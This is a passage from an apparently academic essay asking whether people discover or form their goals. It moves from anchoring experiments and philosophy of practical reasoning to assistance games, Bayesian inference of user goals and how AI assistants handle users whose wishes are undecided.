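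The noise experiments are also disputed. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported failing to replicate one of them. In a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada titled *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

The largest summary is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on many kinds of judgments. On average, people who saw a high anchor gave answers about 0.8 standard deviations above those who saw a low one, a large effect. But the effect seems to shrink or vanish when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake. The product experiment had both features, so the most striking evidence that people lack values for ordinary things comes from conditions where anchoring is least dependable.

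An anchor may also change what people believe without changing their goals. Yoon and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 34% of the participants in one experiment, and 15% in another, thought their social security number was informative. Someone who takes a number as a hint about an object's worth has formed a false belief, and a defender of fixed goals can easily accept that false beliefs change what people ask for. At work, engineers mostly meet numbers that are reasonable to treat as partly informative, such as a competitor's price or a figure somebody typed into a draft specification. These numbers probably do influence engineers, but that is weak evidence that a goal has formed.

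### Preferences waiting for an option

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who had studied how context affects choice, argued in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) that the constructed view of preferences had gone too far. He thought some preferences are inherent and can lie dormant until a person meets an option that suits them. Someone who has never eaten a mango may love the first one she tries, and it would be odd to say that she constructed the taste while eating it.

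Dormant preferences explain quick, strong reactions well, but they explain trade-offs less well. Sofia, the designer who found her charts of deaths too cold, may have been disposed to dislike such charts long before she drew one. It is harder to believe that she also had a dormant preference for exactly how much accuracy to give up for a warmer chart. A person could have many inherent likes and dislikes and still have to work out how to trade them against one another.

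### What happens to an end

The experiments show people being pushed toward an answer. If that were the only way to settle an open detail, forming a goal would just happen to an engineer, and she could not do it well or badly. Several philosophers have tried to explain how a person can reason about an end (their word for a goal), and they disagree about what this reasoning does to the end.

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought that people revise their ends as they find out what the means involve. He used the term *end-in-view* for an outcome that someone foresees and uses to guide what she is doing now. She should expect to revise it, much as she would a hypothesis. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he borrows Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the pork turns out to be delicious, and people start burning down houses to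 get more. The story is funny because no sensible person values roast pork without considering what must be destroyed to get it. A defender of fixed goals could answer that the villagers wanted both pork and houses from the start. Dewey's account is more persuasive when the means have an unfamiliar drawback, because the person then has to decide for the first time how much that drawback matters.

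Another group of philosophers argues that the original end remains and becomes more definite. Aurel Kolnai, in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), and David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), opposed the view that people deliberate only about means. Someone who wants an interesting job can't look for a way to get one until she has some idea of what would count as interesting. Henry Richardson developed this idea in detail in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). To *specify* an end is to add clauses about what, when, how or for whom, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. Many different clauses would meet that condition, and Richardson argues that a person should choose the ones that make all her ends fit together best.

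Elijah Millgram allows for a bigger change in *Practical Induction* (1997), where he argues that people learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as they learn that a certain kind of mushroom makes them ill. Enjoyment counts in favour of an end, and boredom or distress counts against it, so even a clear end can turn out to be a mistake. This learning is a kind of discovery, but it gives little support to the fixed-goal view, because what a person discovers need not be something she already wanted. If Flint found running a company tedious, he may have learned that it was not worth his while, even if he had wholeheartedly wanted it in the spring.

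Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to acquire a value. In one example, a student in a music appreciation class wants to love the music for its own sake but can't yet. She gets herself to listen by thinking of her grade, knowing that this is a poor substitute for the reason she hopes to have later. Stigler and Becker would say that she had a taste for music appreciation before her first concert and only gets better at satisfying it. Callard argues that, through her own efforts, the student acquires a value she only dimly grasped at first. This account fits some careers well, such as that of a programmer who takes up furniture-making because she admires people who care about joints, but it is less useful for understanding how an engineer chooses a battery.

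### Choices between options on a par

The account that most directly contradicts the fixed-goal view is Ruth Chang's. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, describes a committee choosing between two job candidates. Arun is highly productive, but he is poor at solving problems and not much of a team player. Bing is less productive, but creative and excellent in a team. The committee can't say that either is better. If they were exactly equal, any slight improvement in one would make him the better candidate:

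if A = B and A⁺ > A, then A⁺ > B

Here A is Arun, B is Bing and A⁺ is a slightly more productive Arun. The committee could learn that Arun is slightly more productive than it had thought and still find the choice just as hard, so the two were not equal. Chang says they are *on a par*, meaning they can be compared and are in the same neighbourhood of value overall, but their merits are very different and neither is better.

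Chang denies that ignorance is what makes these comparisons difficult. Someone who has just tasted two teas knows how they taste to her, and she can judge that neither is tastier and that slightly improving one would not make it tastier than the other. Chang also denies that the difficulty comes from vagueness in words like "best candidate". An arbitrary definition or a coin toss would be an acceptable way to resolve vagueness, she argues, but nobody should toss a coin to decide whether a child goes into foster care. The tea argument is stronger, because people might refuse to toss the coin if they suspect that there is a right answer about the child and want to look harder for it.

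Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can rationally either *commit* or *drift*. A person who commits puts themselves behind some feature of an option, which gives them a reason they did not have before. A person who drifts chooses an option for its merits without standing behind it in this way. If the committee commits to productivity, it chooses Arun, and productivity counts for more when it compares later candidates. If it drifts toward Arun, it still hires him, but the next choice of this kind is just as hard.

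Chang wants hiring software to report such cases to the committee. If the committee commits, the software should raise the weight of productivity by the smallest amount that puts Arun ahead. Even a program that could predict the commitment perfectly should not make the change in advance, because the new reason exists only once the committee has committed. If the committee only pretended to commit, the software would rank candidates whom the committee still considered on a par.

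So on the first day there could be a fact about what a person will commit to, but no fact about what she is committed to. The argument about dry wood needed this distinction. The drawback is that, in Chang's view, reasons cannot guide a commitment, which makes it look rather like the first price that a student put on a scream, which was arbitrary and shaped the prices that followed. The best reply is probably that the students would disown the price if they learned where it came from, whereas a committee can know that nothing forced its choice and still stand by it.

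### One decision, two accounts

The agency that designed the child bicycle seat first intended it to last as long as one family needed it. After a failed test reopened the brief, the agency allowed for up to 20 years of use, including by later owners.

On Richardson's account, the agency began with the goal of making a safe seat, which left open for whom and for how long. It then added "including children who ride in it second-hand". A seat that meets the new goal also meets the original one, so the agency kept its goal and made it more specific. It could defend the change on the grounds that parents trust the manufacturer and that it would be strange to care about the first child in a seat but not the third. But the agency could have specified its goal badly. Someone could have objected that a more durable seat might cost so much that some parents would go without one.

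Suppose two seats both meet the safety rules. One is cheap and light and will serve one family, and the other costs more and will last for 20 years. Neither is better overall, and a small cut in the price of the durable one would not settle the choice. On Chang's account, the agency could commit to durability, which would give it a reason to favour durability in its next product, such as a pushchair. Or it could drift into building the durable seat and find the choice about the pushchair just as hard.

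Richardson's account fits what Dorst reports better, because the agency and the manufacturer discussed how far their responsibility extended, which suggests they thought some answers were better than others. The seats were probably not on a par either, since a seat that might break in its fifteenth year with a child in it may simply be worse. But the discussion can't have settled everything. The designers still had to decide how much wear a strap should withstand and what that was worth, and their arguments may well not have been enough to determine a figure. Chang's account is most plausible for that decision. The pushchair would provide some evidence, because a team that had only drifted would have no new reason to make it durable.

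### Students, mistakes and excuses

Engineers have test equipment, colleagues and often months, whereas the students who priced a scream had a few minutes and nothing to measure. Experience may well protect people from arbitrary influences. *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) found that an anchor had a stronger effect on what people said they would charge for a task if they had less education and less work experience. But the casino patrons reversed their preferences even though they presumably knew more about betting than most undergraduates.

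Experience should help most with trade-offs a person has made before. An engineer who has bought bearings for twenty years knows what a longer-lasting one is worth to her. If she is designing the first product of its kind, she may never have made the trade-offs that matter most. The objection therefore limits the formed-goal view to unfamiliar decisions but does not refute it.

Colleagues are less of a safeguard against anchoring than they seem. Ariely and colleagues also had groups of six to eight students bid against one another to be paid for listening to the noise. Bids within each group converged over the rounds, while groups with different anchors stayed far apart. For a 60-second noise, bids averaged 67 cents after the low anchor and $2.11 after the high one. An engineering team that agrees on a feature's value may likewise have started from the same number.

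A more serious objection is that path dependence may only show that somebody made a mistake. Suppose two engineers with the same priorities see the same test results in different orders and choose different batteries. Perhaps the same battery was right for both, and one of them gave too much weight to the first result. The third premise supports the formed-goal view only if neither engineer made a mistake.

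For the noises, it is hard to say who was mistaken. In the first noise experiment, the high-anchor group earned less than the low-anchor group ($1.53 against $2.16 each) but also listened to fewer screams, so we would need to know the right price for a scream to say which group got the worse deal. The students' consistency doesn't show what that price is because, as Ariely and colleagues point out, people can be consistent just by remembering their earlier choices. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, likewise note that arbitrary influences can persist through longer series of decisions. If an engineer has applied the same trade-off for a year, her record of decisions doesn't show whether she started with a good reason or by accident.

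The third objection is that people can sincerely misreport why their goals changed. A person whose project fails has a motive to decide that she never wanted it, and a person who has spent a year on a heavy, sturdy lamp has a motive to decide that she values sturdiness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and people readily explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. If people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, an engineer's account of why her goal changed is weak evidence, and Flint's case rests on such an account.

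This objection weakens the fixed-goal view at least as much, though. That view relies on reports of discovery such as "I never really wanted a company", which is what a disappointed founder would say. A new goal can also be real even if it began as an excuse. Suppose an inventor can't sell her lamps, announces that she had always meant to give them away, and then does so every winter for ten years. Her story about the past is false, but by the second or third winter she plainly has the goal. Seeing whether she keeps to a new aim when it requires a sacrifice helps show whether it is more than an excuse.

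### Telling discovery from formation

An experiment with engineers could provide better evidence than people's recollections if it had a second stage. After the engineers made their trade-offs, the researchers would explain how the order of the facts had affected people's choices and let everyone reconsider.

| Evidence | Expected if the engineers discovered a trade-off | Expected if they formed one |
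|---|---|---|
| Rough choices recorded on the first day | Predict the final trade-off, once false beliefs are corrected | Predict what each engineer likes and dislikes, but not the rate of exchange |
| The same facts in different orders | Engineers with similar first-day choices end up close together | They end up apart |
| A chance to reconsider after learning about the effect of order | Those who ended up apart move toward the same answer | They stay apart and stand by their answers, or don't know which to keep |

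The last row matters most because it separates path dependence that people regard as a mistake from path dependence that they accept. Kahneman's informal observations suggest that people regard it as a mistake in the case of the lost theatre ticket, but accept it when policies are described as saving or losing lives.

Even then, an engineer who stood by her answer might only be trying to stay consistent with what she had already said. The researchers could check by asking her to make the same trade-off in an unfamiliar product, where she had no earlier answer to defend. If every engineer moved to the same answer, Chang could still say that no engineer had been committed to it before choosing it. Chang and a defender of fixed goals would then agree on every prediction, and disagree only about whether a choice someone is certain to make is already part of what she wants.

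## Learning a goal that is assumed not to change

Machines have to act before anyone settles whether people have complete goals in advance, and researchers who build machines to help people mostly start by assuming that people do. The assistance game formalizes this assumption precisely enough that we can see what goes wrong when it is false.

### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for one person and one robot. It has these parts:

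- S, the set of states the world can be in
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the person and to the robot
- T, a rule giving the probability of each next state after both have acted
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what the person wants
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players earn for a state and a pair of actions
- P₀, the probability of each combination of starting state and θ
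- γ, a discount factor, like the one for the dog's future rewards

The game starts with a random state and random reward parameters, θ. Only the person sees θ. In each round, the person and the robot both observe the state, act and earn the same reward, and the world moves to a new state. θ never changes during the game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "static".

Flint's story fits this game only if he knew in spring what he would want in autumn. A reward can depend on the date, so θ could stand for "a company until October and a hobby after that", but the person sees θ at the start. The game therefore assumes more than the fixed-goal view, which allows people to be unaware of their own goals.

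Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A person makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot starts by treating every θ as equally likely, and expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3. When she makes two staples, the robot rules out every θ above 1/3, which leaves an average θ of 1/6. The expected value of 90 staples is now 90 × 5/6 = 75, and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

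A person who understands the robot can do better by teaching it. If her θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make the mixed batch, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 later. In the best strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

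To teach this well, she has to know whether her θ is 0.49 or 0.44. That number is the rate at which she would trade one good for another, and people in the pricing experiments seemed least likely to have settled details like this. For example, an engineer who has never traded battery life for brightness cannot teach a robot how much of one she would give up for the other.

### Ten answers to the same question

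The robot's *belief* is a list of probabilities, one for each possible θ. After each action, it updates the list by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability of that action if θ is true

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the robot rescales the results so they add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and this belief. It doesn't need a record of the person's past actions, because the belief already contains whatever they revealed about θ.

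Suppose a machine is helping Flint with his wind monitor and considers only two possible goals for him, a company and a hobby. It starts by treating them as equally likely. Every week it asks him a question about the project, and each answer has a 90% chance of matching his current goal. An answer that points to a company is nine times as likely if he wants a company (90% against 10%), so each such answer multiplies the odds of a company by nine. The odds are 9 to 1 after one such answer, 81 to 1 after two, and 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, after ten.

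Then he stops wanting a company. Each "hobby" answer divides the odds that he wants one by nine, so it takes ten in a row to bring the machine back to even odds. Because one answer in ten is still a slip, getting there will take twelve or thirteen weeks on average, and the machine will keep drafting pitches to funders in the meantime. The machine applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but it mistakenly treats answers about two different goals as evidence about a single goal.

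The figure of 3.5 billion also depends on the answers being independent. The students who put a price on hearing a scream stayed consistent with an arbitrary first price, and Flint may likewise say "company" in the second week partly because he said it in the first. If he is only repeating himself, ten answers provide little more evidence than one, and the odds are closer to 9 to 1.

Even when the goal really is fixed, a robot's starting belief can prevent a person from correcting it in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape she wants, while for the other shape the side and the top are equally good. A competent builder is therefore twice as likely to choose the side if she wants the first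 shape. If the robot starts with a 25% belief in that shape, her move raises it to

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still assigns the other shape a higher probability, and its next block completes that shape. The same thing happens whenever the robot initially assigns the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, however skilled she is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes people choose moves partly to inform it. She can then use a move as a signal, but only if she knows which shape she wants.

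### Bigger games

Early assistance games were tiny because calculating the best strategy took so much computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation exponentially and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. Both improvements rely on the person having full information in the game, an assumption that Flint disputes.

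*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger game, set in Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the player will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. When the assistant built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. With a simulated player, it built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

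Each participant built the same assigned house five times, the first time for practice. Like the people who trained the virtual dog, they had a definite goal because the experimenters gave them one. The result is good evidence that a machine can pick one house out of an enormous number, but little evidence that it can help a player who is still deciding what to build.

Work on language models has kept the same structure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which θ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary language. The assistant asks a question only if it estimates that the answer would improve its actions by more than a set penalty for asking and answering. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for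 a model trained to ask questions using other researchers' method, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. But the users were language models, each given a fixed intent in its instructions.

### One surprising answer, three explanations

If Flint says "company" for months and then says "hobby", a machine playing the basic game can only treat some of his answers as mistakes. There are at least three other explanations, and they call for different responses.

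| What happened | What the earlier answers are worth | What to do with the new one |
|---|---|---|
| He was still learning what running a company is like | Less than they seemed, because he had little experience | Give it more weight |
| He wants something that is not on the machine's list | Little, if he was picking the nearest option | Hold back from fitting it to the list |
| His goal changed | They were right at the time and are now partly out of date | Treat it as possible evidence of a new goal |

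If a designer misjudges why a person's answers are surprising, the fix can make things worse. For example, a machine that learns less from surprising answers, in case its list of possible goals is incomplete, will be especially slow to notice that a goal has changed.

### Still learning what she likes

In a *multi-armed bandit*, a player faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts, and has to divide her time between trying new arms and playing the best one so far. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adds a robot that pulls the arms for her. She suggests an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. She sees the payout, but the robot sees only her suggestions. The arms might be ways for Flint to spend a week, such as pitching or building, and the payout might be whether he had a good week.

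The chances of a payout never change, but the player doesn't know them at first. This is the discovered preference hypothesis with a helper added. It still assumes that the person's goal is fixed, but no longer assumes that she knows it.

Chan and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. If the player already knows the best arm and only makes random slips, the robot can pull the arm she has suggested most often. The expected total regret then stays finite no matter how long they play.

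If she is still learning, the same rule can go wrong permanently. Suppose she knows what building is worth to her but has tried pitching only once, in an unlucky week. She suggests building, the robot copies her most frequent suggestion, and neither of them ever tries pitching again. She keeps suggesting building, so the robot gets no sign that anything is wrong.

The robot can fix this by trying every arm from time to time, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise following her most common suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that if she suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other, the share of pulls that go to the wrong arm approaches zero. The robot helps by getting her to try arms she would have skipped.

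The people who learn best alone are not always the easiest for a robot to help. A player who stays with an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss never stops returning to bad arms when she plays alone. But her next suggestion reveals whether the last pull paid out, so the robot can do the learning for her. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the assisted pair's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy playing alone. Across the strategies that Chan and colleagues tried, regret was lower when the player's early suggestions revealed more about which arm was best (correlation −0.82).

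Whether the robot helped depended on how well it modeled the player's learning. One simulated player chose the arm with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise chose at random. Compared with her playing alone, a robot with the right model of her raised the total reward by 2.1, while a robot that assumed she already knew the best arm lowered it by 4.0. Some mistaken models of learning also did harm. But a robot trained to help this player also helped all the other players whose strategies left room for improvement, so a rough model may sometimes be enough.

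Nobody knows which strategy a real engineer follows, and Chan and colleagues list as a major limitation that they used simple strategies in place of people. A designer also has to decide which of a person's habits are mistakes. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) ext​ends the model to people who avoid risk, and its robot removes this "bias" from the choices they make together. If Flint turned down the risky satellite monitor, such a robot might overrule him. He could reply that he dislikes gambling with his savings, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the robot can't tell from his behaviour alone whether that dislike is a bias or part of what he wants.

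The bandit model also can't represent a change in what Flint enjoys caused by a week of pitching. Chan and colleagues begin by observing that preferences change with experience, but in their model only the player's estimates of the payouts change. If the payouts themselves changed as she played, early results would become outdated, and a robot that explored less over time would be slow to detect the change.

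### A goal that is not on the list

Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the goals on the machine's list. Suppose an assistant for the wind monitor considers two goals that a paraglider might have, a more accurate current reading and a longer battery life. She cares about gusts, which are not on the list, so she asks for a chart of the last hour's wind. To use invented numbers, the assistant estimates that 2% of people who want accuracy would ask for this, and 0.1% of people who want battery life. If it started with even odds, it is now 95% sure that she wants accuracy. After two more requests like this, the odds are 8,000 to 1. The assistant may then recommend a more expensive sensor to make the current reading more accurate, even though she wanted to know about gusts.

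Her request was very unlikely under both listed goals, which was a useful clue that neither explained it well. The assistant lost this clue when it rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, because the rescaled values showed only how likely each goal was relative to the other.

Robots can also misinterpret physical corrections. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person pushing a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot's list of possible goals includes nothing about distance from people, so it interprets the push as a preference about something else and changes its behaviour in ways she did not intend. In the proposed fix, the robot estimates how relevant a correction is to the goals on its list and learns less from corrections that fit none of them. This reduced unintended learning in an in-person study. *Quantifying Hypothesis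 Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the idea to demonstrations and calls the robot's estimate of how well it can explain someone's input "situational confidence".

Learning less keeps the robot from learning the wrong goal, but its arm still comes too close. The robot also can't easily tell whether a push was clumsy or served a goal missing from its list, since both are hard to explain. And it will miss an unlisted goal that resembles a listed one. For example, if the paraglider had asked for readings every ten seconds so that she could judge the gusts herself, the listed goal of accuracy would have explained her request well, and the assistant would have missed her real goal.

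Another fix is to add possible goals as evidence comes in. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) combines proposals of possible goals with Bayesian filtering, so that inference can be open-ended. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model suggest possible intents from the conversation, score how well each fits, and keep or drop earlier suggestions. A language model could probably suggest a goal about gusts after reading a few messages from paragliders. It is less likely to suggest an aim nobody has hinted at, such as the robotics founders' love of robotics.

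Closed lists of possible goals are still common in robotics. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) infers a remote operator's goal from their control input and gaze, but chooses only among "a set of known goals". *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) likewise starts by assigning equal probability to every candidate goal, then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. A closed list is reasonable when the system only has to infer which cup someone is reaching for.

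A very long list of possible goals can also leave out the one a person has. In the Minecraft game, every goal is an arrangement of blocks, and the reward depends only on how closely the building matches it. If a player wants to put the roof on herself because she enjoys building roofs, none of the 10⁴⁰⁰ goals on the list describes what she wants.

A goal missing from the list is consistent with the fixed-goal view, since the paraglider may have cared about gusts for years. But a longer list won't help if the detail is not yet settled, because then no entry is correct yet. A machine that assigns equal probability to every possible trade-off between brightness and battery life does not distinguish between an engineer who has a preferred trade-off she hasn't mentioned and one who has none. When the machine asks her, she will probably name a number, and it will treat that number as evidence of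 what she already wanted, even if she has just made it up.

### When the goal itself changes

To follow a changing goal, a machine can assume that before each answer there is some chance that the goal has switched. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, developed a filter that repeatedly updates a robot's belief about its user's intended goal from several non-verbal signals. As later researchers describe it, the filter allows for switches by adding a step before each update:

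belief that the goal is now g = sum over every earlier goal g′ of (belief in g′ × chance of moving from g′ to g)

Suppose the machine helping Flint assumes a 5% chance that his goal switches before each answer. The probability it gives to "company" never gets much above 99%, because he might have just changed his mind. After ten "company" answers, that probability is 99.3%. Allowing for a switch before the next answer lowers it to 94.4%, or odds of about 17 to 1. If Flint then says "hobby", that divides the odds by nine and lowers the probability to 65%. After allowing for another switch and hearing "hobby" again, the machine gives "company" 16%. The fixed-goal machine needed ten "hobby" answers to get back to even odds.

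Two mistaken answers mislead the machine in exactly the same way. If Flint still wants the company and was merely tired for two weeks, its belief in the company still falls to 16%. It recovers fairly quickly, to 69% after one correct answer and 95% after two, but by then it may have cancelled a meeting with a funder. With a 10% error rate, any given pair of consecutive answers has a 1% chance of containing two slips. The assumed chance of a switch determines how jumpy the machine is:

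| Assumed chance of a switch | Belief in "company" after ten "company" answers | After one "hobby" answer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 91% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 99.3% | 65% | 16% | 3% |
| 20% | 97% | 28% | 6% | 3% |

At 20%, a single mistake outweighs months of evidence. No setting avoids both problems, since a machine that reacts quickly to real changes also reacts quickly to mistakes. A constant rate is also unrealistic for engineering. Flint's intentions changed after prototypes fell over and hobbyists made requests, so a machine could assume a higher chance of a switch after a failed test than after an uneventful week. Before cancelling anything, it could also ask him whether he has changed his mind.

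When a goal changes, some of the old evidence may still be useful. Someone who chops vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew still needs the vegetables. The kitchen robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) keeps several sets of the cook's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe, and adds every new action to each set. If none of the sets then fits a known recipe, the robot infers that the cook has switched and looks for earlier actions that could also serve a new recipe.

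They tested it on simulated cooks who switched once between any two of 30 recipes (870 ordered pairs). It identified the new recipe sooner than Jain and Argall's filter and wasted fewer steps, even when the cooks made mistakes in 10% of their steps. In a single demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the researcher put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, while the older filter had trouble identifying the new recipe until the last step.

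The simulated cooks changed their goals at random, though, and always to another recipe on the list. None of them changed goals because of how the smoothie tasted. The method also can't detect a change of goal until the person starts acting differently. If a company and a hobby both need a sturdier frame, watching Flint build one won't show which he wants.

Changing preferences cause a similar problem when language models are trained on people's comparisons of outputs. According to *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), the usual methods assume that the reward stays the same, so they treat real changes in preference as random errors. Suppose 80% of comparisons favoured longer answers last year and 80% favour shorter ones this year. If a developer pools equal numbers from both years, each length wins half the time, and the model learns that people don't care about length. Giving recent comparisons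 more weight would help, but it would make the model follow short-lived changes in taste and leave it less data to learn from.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game in which the person's preference can be different in every round. She sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both see the reward. Over many rounds, they learn a shared code that connects her preferences to her actions and her actions to its responses. The paper's algorithms guarantee that their average reward eventually reaches at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best unchanging code would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

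This is the most direct answer to Flint's complaint that assistance games assume a fixed intention, but it requires two things. The person must know what she wants in each round, and the whole sequence of preferences must be settled before play begins, so that neither player can affect it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to assist faces fundamental limits if preferences can depend on earlier rounds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models the case where the machine can change what the person wants. Flint's intentions changed because of what he learned from his prototypes, so an assistant that helped him choose which prototype to build next would be outside the guarantee from the start.

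## AI assistants and users who do not yet know what they want

When a request is unclear, an assistant can ask about it. Suppose Flint tells an AI assistant to write the software for his wind monitor and forgets to say which hill it is for. The assistant asks, he names the hill, and the work goes on. The detail was underexpressed, meaning that Flint already knew it but had not said it.

Then the assistant asks how old a reading can get before the display should stop showing it. Flint would object to a reading from yesterday, but he has no figure in mind. He can say he doesn't know, which leaves the assistant without a limit, or he can make up a figure such as ten minutes, which the assistant will treat as a requirement just like the hill.

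For an indeterminate detail like this one, showing him something usually helps more. The assistant could mock up how the display would look during an outage, with one version showing the last reading and its age and the other blank. He would probably have an opinion within seconds. He might find that he wants a warning instead of a cutoff.

In their review of 198 interactive systems, Ram and colleagues separate two kinds of question that look the same on a screen. A *diagnostic* question rules out possibilities to find an answer the user already has. An *exploratory* question helps the user work out an answer. CASEbot, one of the systems they describe, talks people through turning a vague health worry into a structured experiment to try on themselves. Questions can therefore work on details the user has not yet decided, provided they give the user something that helps them think. This table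 shows the pattern Ram and colleagues found and the likely consequences of getting it wrong.

| State of the detail | What systems tend to do | Likely cost of treating it as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Fill in a sensible default and let the user edit it | She answers questions about things she doesn't care about |
| Underexpressed | Ask, or propose an interpretation for her to correct | She gets a menu that may leave out the answer she has |
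| Indeterminate | Offer candidates, or explore the matter with her | She says "I don't know" or invents an answer |

The assistant can't directly observe which row describes its situation. Vague feedback on a draft, such as "not sure, something different", is a clue, but the assistant has to notice it and change its approach. Ram and colleagues found that most systems stick to one approach throughout.

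Checking an interpretation with the user has the same limit. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, give the example of someone who asks for a to-do app. The assistant replies that it will write a basic one in JavaScript and HTML that can add and delete items. Such a reply is a good way to catch a misunderstanding, but a user who has never considered whether tasks should have deadlines can agree with all of it and still dislike the app.

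### A complete task, revealed in pieces

Language models can lose track of what a user wants even when the user knows exactly what that is. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. A second language model played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds over later turns that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

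A model that answers before receiving the detail about melting will give three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 of the 20 snowballs melt each hour, leaving 12. To reach it, the model has to replace its first answer.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and arithmetic. On average, scores were 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list, kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. On the Python task, GPT-4.1 scored 96.6 with the original instruction, 88.7 with the list and 72.6 with one piece at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.4, 95.7 and 68.1. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, splitting the instruction into two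 pieces was enough to hurt performance.

The models had mainly become less reliable. Their best attempts at a task were only about 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute this to the models proposing a full answer too early, filling the gaps with guesses and then building on their own mistakes. Longer replies contained more guesses. The two models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

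All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose much less. The explanation is still useful here because the simulated user's goal was complete from the start and never changed. A user who complains that an assistant keeps losing track of what she wants may not have changed her mind. Each new piece of information only added to the earlier ones, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a user does change her mind. A model that keeps its first guess despite a new fact will probably keep it then too.

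A user who has not yet decided on a detail may need to see a draft to find out what she wants, so an assistant should not always hold back its drafts until it knows everything. It can serve both this user and one who already knows what she wants if it treats an early draft as something to react to and is ready to throw it away before building the real thing.

### An assistant trained on undecided users

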